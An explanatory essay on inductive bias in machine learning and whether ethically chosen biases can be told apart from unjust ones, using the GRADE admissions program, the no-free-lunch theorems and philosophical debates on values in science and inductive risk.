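# Inductive Bias and Values in Machine Learning: Can Ethically Chosen Biases Be Separated from Unjust Ones?

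## What inductive bias is and why every learner needs it

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of a person writing it by hand. Any finite set of examples fits many different rules, and those rules disagree about cases outside the set. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system choose one of them. The term is neutral, although "bias" in ordinary speech nearly always implies blame. Dignum and Bensch, in *Bias in Machine Learning*, observe that most research on bias in machine learning now uses the word to mean social discrimination, where it once usually meant inductive bias. Both meanings are relevant when a learned rule is used to make decisions about people.

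University admissions are one example. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013), in *GRADE*, describe a program they built to help the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin select PhD students. They trained it on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, each labeled with the committee's decision. For each of 588 new applicants in 2013, GRADE estimated the probability that the committee would admit them. Reviewers then fully read the files with middling probabilities and only checked those with the highest and lowest. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that this cut reviewing time by at least 74%.

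In December 2020, amid public criticism, the department announced it had dropped the program. A university spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that GRADE had become too difficult to maintain, while the department, in a statement preserved in the AI Incident Database, cited the potential to encode bias. The practice has spread, and Carapezza (2026), in *With little oversight, colleges are using AI to handle admissions work*, reports that colleges now use AI to sort and evaluate applicants.

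GRADE's critics said that it perpetuated old prejudices, and its developers answered that it only replicated what the committee already did. But past decisions, fair or not, do not determine how a program should treat an applicant unlike any in its training data. Something else must determine that, and the people who build the program choose much of it, knowingly or not. Could they choose it for ethical reasons, and could anyone then distinguish their ethical choice from a prejudice?

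### Mitchell's argument

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of bias in a 1980 paper, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Gordon and desJardins quote it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", not counting whether each one fits all the training examples. Mitchell argued that a learner without a bias cannot generalise at all. A toy version of the admissions problem shows why.

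Suppose an application has three yes/no features: high grades, strong letters of recommendation, and a well-known school. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of applicant, and the committee has already ruled on five.

| High grades | Strong letters | Well-known school | Past decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | admit |
| yes | no | yes | admit |
| no | yes | yes | reject |
| no | yes | no | reject |
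| no | no | no | reject |
| yes | yes | no | none yet |
| yes | no | no | none yet |
| no | no | yes | none yet |

A rule assigns "admit" or "reject" to each of the eight kinds of applicant, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The five decisions eliminate all but 2³ = 8 of them, one for each way of filling in the last three rows. On each of those rows, four of the remaining rules assign "admit" and four assign "reject". Further decisions leave the undecided rows tied. A sixth leaves four rules, which split two against two on each remaining row, and a seventh leaves two rules that differ on the last. The tie for any kind of applicant breaks only when the committee decides that kind, and the learner can then recall the decision without having to predict it.

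If we assume that a better qualification never counts against anyone, only three of the eight rules remain. One requires only high grades, another requires high grades and at least one of the other two features, and the third requires high grades and a well-known school. All three reject the applicant from a well-known school with low grades and weak letters, so the learner can now predict the decision for an applicant it has not seen. That prediction depends on the assumption, and nothing in the five decisions supports the assumption over its rivals.

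It is still unclear whether to admit the two applicants with high grades from a little-known school. A learner that prefers short rules will choose "high grades" alone and admit both, while one that assumes the committee cares about schools will choose the third rule and reject both.

Real problems are worse, because twenty yes/no features already make more than a million kinds of applicant, and GRADE had 427 inputs and fewer than 1,500 examples. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits many incompatible conclusions. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, reviews a theory on which bias is whatever resolves underdetermination, in people as much as in machines. Her simplest example is eyesight. A shaded disc on a flat page looks like a bump or a hollow depending on where the light comes from, and the human visual system assumes that it comes from above.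 This assumption is usually right because the sun is overhead, and no one could see depth in a flat retinal image without some such assumption. The no-free-lunch theorems address whether one bias could be best for every problem.

### Where the bias comes in

In a working system the bias sits in several places, and GRADE has nearly all of them.

The model class, the set of rules that a learner is able to output, comes first. Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, give the textbook illustration: a learner that can only draw straight lines will never fit the curve y = x², however much data it gets. In a neural network the architecture, meaning the number of units and the pattern of connections between them, plays this part. GRADE used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

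p(admit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

In such a model, a feature changes every applicant's score by the same amount, whatever else is in the file, unless the designers add a combined feature by hand. Waters and Miikkulainen added four, including one that combined undergraduate grades with the school's reputation. They also defined reputation, using three categories assigned by faculty members: "elite", "good" and "other". Any school not listed as elite or good counted as "other".

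A prior is the set of probabilities that a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees data. Bayes's rule says how data should change them:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

Here h is a hypothesis, D the data, P(h) the prior, and P(h | D) the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. In the toy problem, each of the eight surviving rules predicts the five decisions perfectly, so P(D | h) is 1 for all of them and their posteriors are proportional to their priors. If the prior is equal for all 256 rules, each survivor has a posterior of 1/8 and every undecided applicant has a 4/8 chance of admission. The equal prior looks fair, but a learner that uses it learns nothing about the undecided applicants. Suppose instead that the learner assigns a prior of 1/2 to "high grades" and 1/4 to each of the two stricter rules. Then an applicant with high grades and strong letters from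 a little-known school has a 3/4 chance.

GRADE put a prior of this sort on schools. Its data held 714 institutions, most of them too rare to judge on their own record. For a school with n⁺ past admissions and n⁻ rejections, the program estimated the admission rate as

(α + n⁺) / (α + n⁺ + β + n⁻)

where α and β act like imaginary earlier applicants. The makers set them so that a school with no record got the average admission rate of all schools that had sent two applicants or fewer. With α = 1 and β = 9, figures chosen here only for ease of arithmetic, an unknown school starts at 10%. One successful applicant lifts it to 2/11, about 18%. An applicant from a small college thus inherits the record of strangers from other small colleges. That is sensible statistics, and one can see why the applicant might object.

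The loss function sets the penalty for each kind of error during training. GRADE uses the log loss, which is symmetric: scoring an admitted applicant too low gets the same penalty as scoring a rejected one too high by the same margin. A department might weigh these errors differently. If it thinks overlooking a strong applicant is five times as bad as wasting a review on a weak one, it should read in full any file whose probability p of being strong is above one in six, since 5p exceeds 1 − p exactly when p exceeds 1/6. If it weighted the two errors equally, the threshold would be one half.

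Designers often add a penalty for complexity, and GRADE's penalty grew with the total size of the weights. It drove all but 58 of the 427 weights to zero. The weights for gender, ethnicity and national origin were among the zeros when the developers included them as features. These zeros don't establish that the committee decided on academic merit, as Waters and Miikkulainen concluded, because the penalty favors a model that leaves gender out when other features already carry the same information. The zero for gender is some evidence against a large separate effect of gender, but not evidence that the remaining features affect men and women equally. Critics quoted by Inside Higher Ed pointed to some of those features, namely the names of women's colleges and historically Black universities, and the different words that referees use for female students.

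The training procedure matters too, though it mattered little in GRADE because any competent method of fitting a penalised logistic regression gives much the same answer. In a neural network, many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and the starting point, the step size and when training stops all affect which set training reaches. Dignum and Bensch propose calling the effect of such settings "hyper-parameter bias".

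GRADE learned from four years of one committee's decisions, so it was trained to predict the committee's approval rather than a student's later success. Its inputs left out publications and awards because its makers had no reliable way to extract them. In strict usage, none of this is inductive bias. Bridewell and colleagues treat inductive bias as a property of the learning algorithm and sampling bias as a property of the data. Many writers on ethics define bias more broadly, since a harmless algorithm trained on a lopsided dataset can behave the same way as a prejudiced rule. Johnson counts such a pattern as a bias of the system. Bias in the algorithm and bias in the data both matter ethically, but they require different fixes, so it is useful to keep "inductive bias" for the learner's own preferences and to discuss bias in the training data separately.

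### Statistical bias and unjust bias

Statisticians call an estimate biased if, averaged over repeated samples, it misses the true value in a consistent direction. This kind of bias is often not a defect, because it can come with a smaller overall error. Suppose half the applicants from a little-known school merit admission, but the school has sent only one. The raw record then gives an estimate of either 0% or 100%, which is right on average but has a mean squared error of 0.25. The estimate with the imaginary applicants is 9% or 18%, which is always far too low, but its mean squared error is only about 0.13. The inductive bias has produced a statistical bias and roughly halved the error.

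But those errors all disadvantage the same people, good applicants from a school that nobody on the committee has heard of. Unjust bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats people that wrongs those affected, and we can't determine whether these applicants are wronged by calculating squared error.

Accuracy can even be the problem when the decisions a model predicts are unjust. In the 1970s a staff member at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to screen applicants and adjusted it until its scores showed a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's own gradings. The program marked down women and people with non-European names. As many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of sex or racial origin. A 1988 British Medical Journal editorial, *A Blot on the Profession*, stressed that the program introduced no new bias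 and only reflected what was already in the system. Dignum and Bensch note more generally that most statistical tests of bias take the recorded decisions as correct, so a model can pass them and still be as biased as the people it copies.

### Kelly's definition

In his 2022 book *Bias: A Philosophical Study*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly starts from the uses of "bias" that imply criticism and treats bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. To also cover loaded dice and biased coins, where the word implies no criticism, he turns to symmetry, the standard of treating like cases alike in the respects that matter in context. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2024) applies this idea to machine learning and defines bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard".

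The definition fits the toy problem well. All eight surviving rules fit the evidence equally well, so a learner that favours one of them breaks a symmetry. This is not wrong, because the learner could not predict without doing so. A committee that rejects one of two equally qualified applicants because of her sex also breaks a symmetry, but it should have kept that one.

Philosophers have criticized the account on several grounds. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* imagines a basketball referee who always mistakes one foul for another, for both teams equally. He systematically departs from the rules, but he seems incompetent rather than biased. In *Comments on Kelly* (2025), Berker argues against positing a blameless sense of "bias". Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), defends that sense and also argues, against Johnson, that many standard cases of bias have little to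 do with underdetermination. He has a point, since an evaluator who ignores a woman's excellent mathematics grades has enough evidence and disregards it. The blameless sense is hard to give up in machine learning because Mitchell's argument is about such biases. A more serious limit of the symmetry definition is that it doesn't supply the standard for deciding which cases are alike. For example, it doesn't settle whether two applicants with the same grades from different schools are like cases.

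That difficulty involves two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether inductive biases carry values. For example, is preferring "high grades" to "high grades and a well-known school" because it is shorter a purely technical choice, or partly a moral and political one? The second is whether anyone can identify which of the available biases are just. A person could believe that every choice in GRADE expressed a value and still doubt that any test could separate the fair choices from the unfair ones.

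## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove about bias and values

The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results from the 1990s, show that no single bias is best for every problem. Mitchell's argument shows that every learner needs some bias, but it leaves open the possibility that designers could use the same one everywhere, without anyone's values entering into the choice. Some readers have drawn much stronger conclusions from the theorems, that no learning algorithm is better than any other and that moral or political values must therefore play a part in deciding what to infer from data.

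### Wolpert's average

The best-known version comes from Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. It concerns only cases outside the training set, since a learner can memorise the rest. Suppose there are finitely many kinds of case, each has a true label of yes or no, and every mistake costs the same. Then for any learning algorithm A and any training set S that leaves some kinds out,

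average over all labelings of (A's error rate outside S) = 1/2

where every possible labeling gets equal weight. Wolpert's own setting is more general and allows labels that are partly random.

The toy admissions problem shows why this holds. Five past decisions left three kinds of applicant undecided, and eight rules fit those decisions. Whatever a learner predicts for the three undecided kinds, one of the eight rules agrees with it on all three, three rules agree on two, three agree on one, and one agrees on none. The average error is therefore (1×0 + 3×1/3 + 3×2/3 + 1×1)/8 = 1/2. A learner that admits people for high grades and one that admits them for low grades both have this average error. The count is the same for any other decisions on the same five applicants, so the average over all 256 rules is also 1/2.

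Wolpert applied the result to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning algorithms. An engineer holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on the part held back. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one that makes the most errors. Loosely speaking, anti-cross-validation wins on "as many" problems as cross-validation does. Wolpert was asking what anyone can prove about the two methods without assumptions about the problem, not claiming that they do equally well in practice.

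The tie also depends on how errors are scored. Schurz's *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* shows that the losses for a prediction, summed over all possible outcomes, must be the same for every prediction. Counting mistakes meets this condition. Scoring does not meet it if a department thinks overlooking a strong applicant is five times as bad as wasting a review. Leaving a file unread then has a loss of 5 if the applicant is strong and 0 if the applicant is weak, while reading it has a loss of 0 or 1, respectively. If strong and weak applicants are equally likely, the average losses are 2.5 and 0.5, so a program that sends every file for a full reading beats one that sends none. This difference comes only from how the department weighs the two errors, since neither program has learned anything about the applicants.

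### The textbook theorem

*Understanding Machine Learning*, a 2014 textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, gives a worst-case version of the theorem that doesn't assume all problems are equally likely. For any yes/no classification algorithm trained on m examples, where m is at most half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution of labeled inputs that some rule classifies perfectly but on which the algorithm's expected error is at least 1/4. This error is measured over all inputs, including those in the training set. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, wrote the theorem in a form that a computer can check.

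The proof uses 2m equally common kinds of case, so m examples leave at least half of the kinds unseen. For any unseen kind, the possible labelings form pairs that differ only on that kind. Both labelings in a pair produce the same training data, so the learner makes the same prediction for both and is right on one and wrong on the other. Averaged over all labelings, the learner errs on half of the unseen kinds, so its overall error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. On at least one labeling, its error must be at least as high as this average. An algorithm that ignored the data and always output that labeling would make no errors on it.

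Since an error rate can't exceed 1, an expected error of 1/4 means the learner has at least a one in seven chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more.

The proof uses the average over labelings only to find a bad case. The condition on m is also easy to meet. With twenty yes/no features, the theorem applies to a department unless it has more than half a million applications. Below that number, every learner the department could use will fail on some admissions problem that another learner could solve.

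### A world in which nothing can be learned

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, accept that there is no universal learner but reject the claim that all learners are equivalent. Giving equal weight to every labeling is a very strong assumption about the world, even though it looks like no assumption at all. It amounts to supposing that the committee tossed a fair coin for each kind of applicant. No toss has any bearing on the next, so no algorithm can learn from past decisions, and they all tie.

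Wolpert anticipated this objection and replied that anyone who prefers other weights must justify them, and that as many possible weightings favor algorithm A as favor algorithm B. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this count treats all weightings as equal, and so makes the same assumption again, this time about the weightings themselves. They also think the burden of proof is on Wolpert, since he asserts the equivalence. This seems right, because declining to assume that the world is regular does not show that it is random.

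Equal weights also depend on how someone defines the labels. If the labels are "admit" and "reject", an applicant awaiting a decision has a 1/2 chance of rejection. If the department instead records "admit with funding", "admit without funding" and "reject", the chance falls to 1/3, although nothing about the applicant or the committee has changed. Such puzzles, the best known of which is Bertrand's paradox, are a main reason most philosophers and statisticians no longer believe that ignorance calls for equal probabilities. Choosing the two-label description as the correct one would be an assumption about the problem, and equal weights were supposed to require no such assumptions.

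These points don't affect the textbook theorem, which still seems to leave every learner without a justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, and that the model (a class of candidate rules, or a prior) supplies the bias. One can fairly expect such an algorithm to do as well as possible given the model, and mathematicians can prove that some algorithms do this and others don't.

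The simplest example is a method that picks, from a finite class H of rules, the one with the fewest errors on the training set. Suppose the applicants are independent draws from one population. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's error rate is within ε of the best rule in the class, provided that the number of examples n is at least

(2/ε²) × ln(2|H|/δ)

where |H| is the number of rules in the class. Say the department records twenty yes/no features and considers only rules of the form "admit anyone who has everything on this list". There are 2²⁰ possible lists, and about 3,500 applications are enough to come within ten percentage points of the best one with 95% probability. If the department considers every possible rule on those features, the same formula calls for about 145 million applications. A method that picks the rule with the most errors has no such guarantee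 for either class.

The guarantee is relative to the class. If the committee trades one qualification off against another, no list will match its decisions well, and the department will get only the best of the poor matches. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that a model's assumptions need support, that this support will rest on further assumptions, and that the regress may have no end. They still prefer this to a single enormous assumption that the world is suited to learning, because it is closer to how people justify conclusions in practice. The department, for example, can use its old files to explain why it thinks a list will do.

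### Dotan's argument for non-epistemic values

Philosophers who hold that moral and political values shape scientific inference have often argued from examples. Dotan notes in a 2018 conference abstract, *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, that an opponent can dismiss these examples as the lapses of imperfect scientists or as products of politically loaded fields such as social science and environmental studies. A theorem about all learning algorithms would be harder to dismiss. Dotan's full argument, in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning* (2020), runs roughly as follows.

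1. Without assumptions about the problem, all hypotheses that fit the past data have the same expected accuracy on new cases. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer one of them.
2. Other traditional epistemic values, such as simplicity and breadth of scope, can't break the tie. An epistemic value is a standard tied to getting at the truth, so each of these would need a justification in terms of accuracy, and step 1 has ruled that out.
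3. Something has to decide, and the natural candidates are non-epistemic values, which include moral, political and practical ones.

Step 1 is too strong. Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non‑epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, deny that the theorems give all hypotheses the same average expected error. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, a preprint from December 2025, rejects the claim because it depends on Wolpert's equal weights. But he adds that Dotan doesn't need it. She needs only the claim that the data are compatible with several hypotheses and that a learner needs further assumptions to choose among them, and the textbook theorem supports this.

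The weaker premise makes the argument much less new. It becomes an argument from ordinary underdetermination, which Mitchell's argument had already brought into machine learning, and in Sterkenburg's view the theorem only states that underdetermination more precisely. Dotan holds instead that the theorem's challenge is distinct from other forms of underdetermination and from Hume's problem of induction, which is that past regularities support a prediction only if one already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Without the equal weights, it is hard to see what the difference could be.

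Sterkenburg objects to step 2, arguing that designers can choose a bias for the sake of accuracy without first justifying a general virtue like simplicity. His example is a neural network that LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from zip codes. They knew that a detector for a small feature, such as the end of a stroke, is likely to be useful all over an image if it is useful in one part. So they designed a network that applies the same detectors everywhere, which excluded many possible rules before training began. Their belief about the shapes of digits gave them reason to expect that this design would misread fewer zip codes.

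Dotan could reply that beliefs about digits come from earlier experience, and that learning from that experience also required a bias. This is true, but it creates a problem for step 3. If a bias must be justified without assuming anything, non-epistemic values can't justify it either. Sterkenburg points out that if they could, they would solve Hume's problem. Wolpert's theorem covers all algorithms, including those that people choose on moral grounds. Suppose a department decides, out of fairness, to predict success for every applicant with high grades from a little-known school. Averaged over all labelings, its predictions for undecided applicants are wrong half the time, like those of any other algorithm.

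If designers may use what they know about the domain, they already have a reason to prefer some algorithms over others and don't need values to choose between them. Dotan maintains that values are essential even when scientists restrict the range of possible datasets, as they do in practice. She may be right, but the no-free-lunch theorems can't show this because they are about all possible datasets.

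Values can, however, guide decisions under uncertainty. The department that considers some mistakes worse than others can use that judgment to decide what to do with a file when nobody knows whether the applicant is strong, even though the judgment doesn't make any applicant more likely to be strong. This is a good reason to think that values belong in the design of an admissions program, and it applies however regular the world is, without depending on a no-free-lunch theorem.

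Sikorski and Liu reject Dotan's argument and also defend the possibility of science in which only epistemic values bear on whether to accept a claim. They cite the Robot Scientist, a system described in 2004 that proposes hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, and interprets the results. They argue that only epistemic values affect how it constructs and tests hypotheses. That conclusion depends on where one looks for values. Sterkenburg looks at the engineers' choices and finds that, even in the digit reader, accuracy did not dictate all of them. For instance, LeCun and colleagues trained it on squared error because their training method can't work with a plain count of mistakes. He concludes that practical considerations always enter when someone turns a theory of learning into a working program. He leaves open whether mathematical convenience belongs in the same category as fairness.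 The difference is large, since a department could admit that convenience shaped its software and still deny that anyone's politics did.

### Is simplicity enough?

Another response to the theorems is that the problems people face have much in common, so one bias could serve for nearly all of them. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) made a theoretical case for a universal bias toward simplicity in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) added experiments in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*.

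Goldblum and colleagues measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs the data. Random data almost never have a short program. The chance that a program can be 20 or more bits shorter than the random string it outputs is less than one in 500,000. So nearly every dataset is patternless under Wolpert's equal weights, and Goldblum and colleagues prove that no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on a large enough dataset with random labels. But when they used small trained networks to compress the labels in real tables of data on various subjects, the labels usually shrank to well below their original size.

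Neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. Convolutional networks are designed to find patterns among neighboring pixels. Goldblum and colleagues turned rows from tables of data, such as airline delays, into images with one pixel per column, so that which pixels were neighbors meant nothing. The networks still predicted well, and a mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of the learned rules accounted for most of their performance. The language model GPT-3 gave number sequences exponentially lower probability as the formulas behind them grew longer, and the effect was strongest in its larger versions. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random weights, produced simple repeating sequences far more often than chance would.

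Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in debates about which biases to build into models. This is fair for Wolpert's average, but the textbook theorem still applies, since a preference for simplicity also fails on some problems. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, a forum post, notes that even an idealised simplicity-seeking predictor does worse than chance forever on some sequences. But this failure matters little in practice if such sequences rarely come up.

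How simple a rule is depends on the language used to write it. This is one difficulty for the makers of an admissions program, who might say that their only bias was towards simple rules and that simplicity has nothing to do with morals. In the toy problem, "high grades" was shorter than "high grades and a well-known school". But GRADE has a combined feature for grades and school reputation, so a rule that uses both needs only one weight, and the penalty for complexity barely affects it. Goldblum and colleagues define complexity relative to a fixed language, and in a program like GRADE the designers choose much of that language when they choose the features.

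A preference for simple rules can also distribute errors unevenly. Suppose the rule that fits most applicants fails for those with foreign transcripts, that writing an exception for them takes 40 bits, and that the exception saves one bit for each such applicant in the data. A learner that minimises the total length will add the exception only if the data include more than 40 of these applicants. If there are 30, it will apply the general rule to them. This is statistically reasonable, because 30 cases are weak evidence for a separate rule. The applicants from small colleges were in the same position.

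A prejudice can be very simple. The program at St George's subtracted points for a non-European name, which is a short rule. A learner that favors short rules would easily pick it up from that panel's gradings and would predict those gradings more accurately as a result. Goldblum and colleagues' evidence shows that simplicity helps to predict labels, regardless of what the labels record.

The theorems apply in the same way to applicants and to handwritten digits. In both cases they prove that the learner must have some bias and that no bias succeeds on every problem. They don't prove that the bias must be a moral one. Knowledge of how people write seems enough to justify most of a digit reader's bias. It is much less clear that similar factual knowledge is enough for an admissions program, but arguments that its bias involves values have to be based on what the program is for and who suffers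 from its mistakes.

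## Philosophical arguments that design choices carry values

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson argues that even a superhuman engineer with no interest in profit or promotion could not build a decision-making program that was free of values. She sets aside prejudiced data and careless programmers because those are accidents that someone might fix. Her claim is about programs that learn from real data and affect real people.

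Johnson starts from underdetermination, as Mitchell did, and calls anything that resolves it a "canon" of inductive inference. Canons include rules of thumb in human thinking, theoretical virtues in science and constraints in software. Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, counts inductive bias as one kind of canon. He distinguishes canons from the more basic assumption that the future will resemble the past, which yields no prediction by itself because the future could resemble the past in many ways. For example, a committee that has admitted only applicants with both high grades and strong letters would be consistent with its past decisions whether it now required high grades or strong letters.

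The usual list of acceptable canons comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who in 1977 named accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Philosophers came to treat these as the standard epistemic values. According to the value-free ideal, only values of this kind should influence what anyone infers from evidence. Moral and political values may decide which problems scientists study and which experiments they may perform on people, but not what they conclude. An opponent of the ideal has to show that it is impossible in principle or that scientists would be wrong to pursue it, since examples of scientists who fell short of it don't refute it.

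### Two readings of Longino

Helen Longino, a feminist philosopher of science, argued in the 1990s that nobody can cleanly separate epistemic values from social and political ones. She proposed a second list of values alongside Kuhn's: empirical adequacy, novelty, ontological heterogeneity (allowing for many different kinds of thing), complexity of interaction, applicability to human needs, and diffusion of power. Some of her values conflict with Kuhn's. His criterion of consistency favors theories that agree with what scientists already accept, while her criterion of novelty favors theories that depart from it.

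Johnson finds two arguments here. One, which she calls the justification argument, concerns how anyone chooses between the lists. A scientist who thinks that accepted theories have helped to oppress women has a political reason to want novelty. One who prefers consistency is accepting the status quo, which Longino also regards as political. If the choice of list depends on political values, so do the conclusions that follow from it. Defending Kuhn's list by appealing to the values on it would beg the question.

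The constitutive argument is about the canons themselves. How simple a theory is depends partly on the world it describes, which may be unjust. Johnson's example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992. By her account, the clinical trials ignored average differences in metabolism between men and women, and both were recommended the same dose. Twenty years later, researchers studying sleep aids and driving found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice what they should. Many women still had enough of the drug in their systems the next morning to make driving dangerous. Johnson argues that the trial researchers kept things simple by assuming one kind of patient, and that in a society that privileges men, they assumed a male one.

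The example doesn't quite establish her point. The dose was wrong for women, so a researcher who cared only about accuracy would also have had reason to object, and evidence exposed the mistake. The example does show how easily people accept a simplifying assumption as common sense when it doesn't hurt them. The learner that applied the general rule to 30 applicants with foreign transcripts made the same kind of simplification, but in that case there was too little data to show that anything was wrong.

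The justification argument also has a gap. Someone can insist on consistency with accepted theory because the theory has passed many tests, and that reason holds even if the choice is also politically convenient.

Still, the line between epistemic and other values is less clear than defenders of the value-free ideal would like. Brown's *For Values in Science* discusses the philosopher Daniel Steel's definition, on which a value is epistemic if it promotes the attainment of truth, directly or indirectly. By that test, a commitment to women's equality that led researchers to study women's metabolism would count as epistemic. Brown sees this as a problem for the value-free ideal. One could also conclude that political commitments sometimes belong in science because they help researchers get the facts right.

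### Sterkenburg's reply

Much of the dispute depends on what it means to call an algorithm value-laden. Sterkenburg takes it as a claim about engineers' choices and borrows a classification from the philosopher Zina Ward. Values may cause a choice, and a choice may affect things that people value. Both are true of almost any machine learning project, since someone wanted it built and its results will affect people, so pointing out either one adds little.

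Whether values supply the reasons for a choice is a more interesting question. Ward distinguishes the reasons that motivate a choice from the reasons that justify it. Her example is a politician who votes to expand health benefits for the elderly because he owns a nursing home company, but who cites inequalities in health care. His motive is greed, but the justification may still be sound. Similarly, an engineer might choose a short admissions rule because it is cheap to maintain but defend it by saying that it will predict well, and exposing the motive would not refute that defense.

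Sterkenburg then returns to the division between a general rule for learning and the bias supplied to it. For a Bayesian learner, the rule is Bayes's rule and the bias is the prior. If a chemist is already confident that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form, and puts this into the prior, then observing the form of one sample of a salt is enough to make it highly probable that all samples of the salt share it. The chemist chooses this prior because of a belief about crystals. Sterkenburg sees no need to call such a belief a value, so Longino's argument about values doesn't obviously apply to it.

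The general rules have justifications too. Someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, and philosophers argue similarly for updating by Bayes's rule. These arguments are part of a general theory of rational learning, and an engineer can rely on them in any social setting. Sterkenburg concedes that they are controversial, and that an argument about losing money may be more practical than epistemic.

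His answer on simplicity comes from learning theory. A learner with a small class of rules provably needs far fewer examples to be confident of coming close to the best rule in that class. A department with a few thousand files therefore has a reason to keep the class small for the sake of accuracy, even if it doesn't value simplicity itself.

LeCun and colleagues had epistemic reasons of both kinds for the design of their 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, which assigned one of ten labels to each 16 × 16 pixel image. They tried to use as few adjustable weights as they could without making the network too weak for the task, because a smaller class of rules improves the odds of generalizing. They used their knowledge of shapes to decide which weights they could spare. For example, they saved weights by applying the same stroke detector all over the image, which a later textbook compares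 to an infinitely strong prior belief that a stroke looks the same wherever it appears.

Sterkenburg doesn't conclude that the digit reader was value-free. Its images came from mail that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office, and someone had to judge that these were representative enough. LeCun and colleagues blamed some of its errors on writing styles missing from the training set. Automating the work also had consequences for the people who had been reading zip codes. Even within the learning algorithm, LeCun and colleagues had to choose how each unit responds to its inputs and which random weights to start from, and nothing they knew about digits determined those choices.

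He and Johnson agree that values always enter design choices, but they disagree about how. She derives this from the nature of induction, while he observes it in what engineers do. He also holds that an epistemic reason is still epistemic when other considerations outweigh it, as when designers accept lower accuracy for the sake of fairness. His view fits such cases better, because if accuracy were really just a moral value, it would be hard to say what those designers had given up.

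His reply is weak in how it isolates the learning algorithm. He treats the choice of loss function, along with any fairness criterion, as part of stating the problem, so underdetermination arises only afterwards. But he admits that this separation fails in practice, since LeCun and colleagues chose their loss partly to suit their training method. He also sets aside the argument from inductive risk, which is mainly about losses and which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest argument that values are necessary.

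### The argument from inductive risk

Richard Rudner gave a classic version of this argument in 1953. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be, Rudner wrote, "will depend on how serious a mistake would be." In Johnson's adaptation of his illustration, engineers should demand more confidence in a seat belt buckle than in a buckle for trousers. Similarly, 75% accuracy can be good enough for a program that detects people only to switch on the office lights, but it would be terrible in a self-driving car.

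A medical screening program makes the point in numbers. It estimates each patient's probability p of having a disease and flags some patients for further tests. Say a false alarm costs 1, in whatever unit, and a miss costs 4. By the same calculation as for the admissions files, the program should flag anyone whose p is above 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, while equal costs would put the threshold at 0.5. Now imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 700 have a 5% chance of the disease, 200 have a 30% chance and 100 have a 70% chance. On average the two thresholds give these results:

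| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Total mistakes | Total cost if a miss costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 95 | 125 | 410 |
| 0.2 | 170 | 35 | 205 | 310 |

The lower threshold makes 80 more mistakes but is still the better choice if missing the disease is four times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test. Both rows use the same correct probabilities, so more accurate predictions of the same kind wouldn't settle which threshold to use. Two doctors may agree on every fact about the patients and still disagree about the threshold. The default of 0.5 also depends on a value judgment, because it is right only if a missed disease and an unnecessary test are equally bad, and few patients would say they are.

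Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that value judgments about errors belong in training a model as well as in using it. Engineers can weight each type of error by its seriousness and train the model to minimize the weighted total instead of the number of errors. In Karaca's example of classifying loan applicants, a bank that values risk-taking will consider it worse to reject a good customer, while one that values security will consider it worse to accept a bad one. The two banks can end up with different models from the same records.

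Suppose a bank's model can learn only two rules. The strict rule rejects 20 good customers and accepts 10 bad ones, while the lenient rule rejects 8 good customers and accepts 30 bad ones. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, training selects the strict rule, which makes 30 mistakes rather than 38. If rejecting a good customer costs four times as much as accepting a bad one, the strict rule costs 90 units and the lenient rule 62, so training selects the lenient rule. These costs cover only the bank's losses. A good customer who is refused a loan also loses something, and someone has to decide whether to include that loss.

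Karaca describes training that weights all errors equally as an attempt to maximize predictive accuracy. Sterkenburg replies that even this choice is not purely epistemic, because counting mistakes is only one way to measure accuracy.

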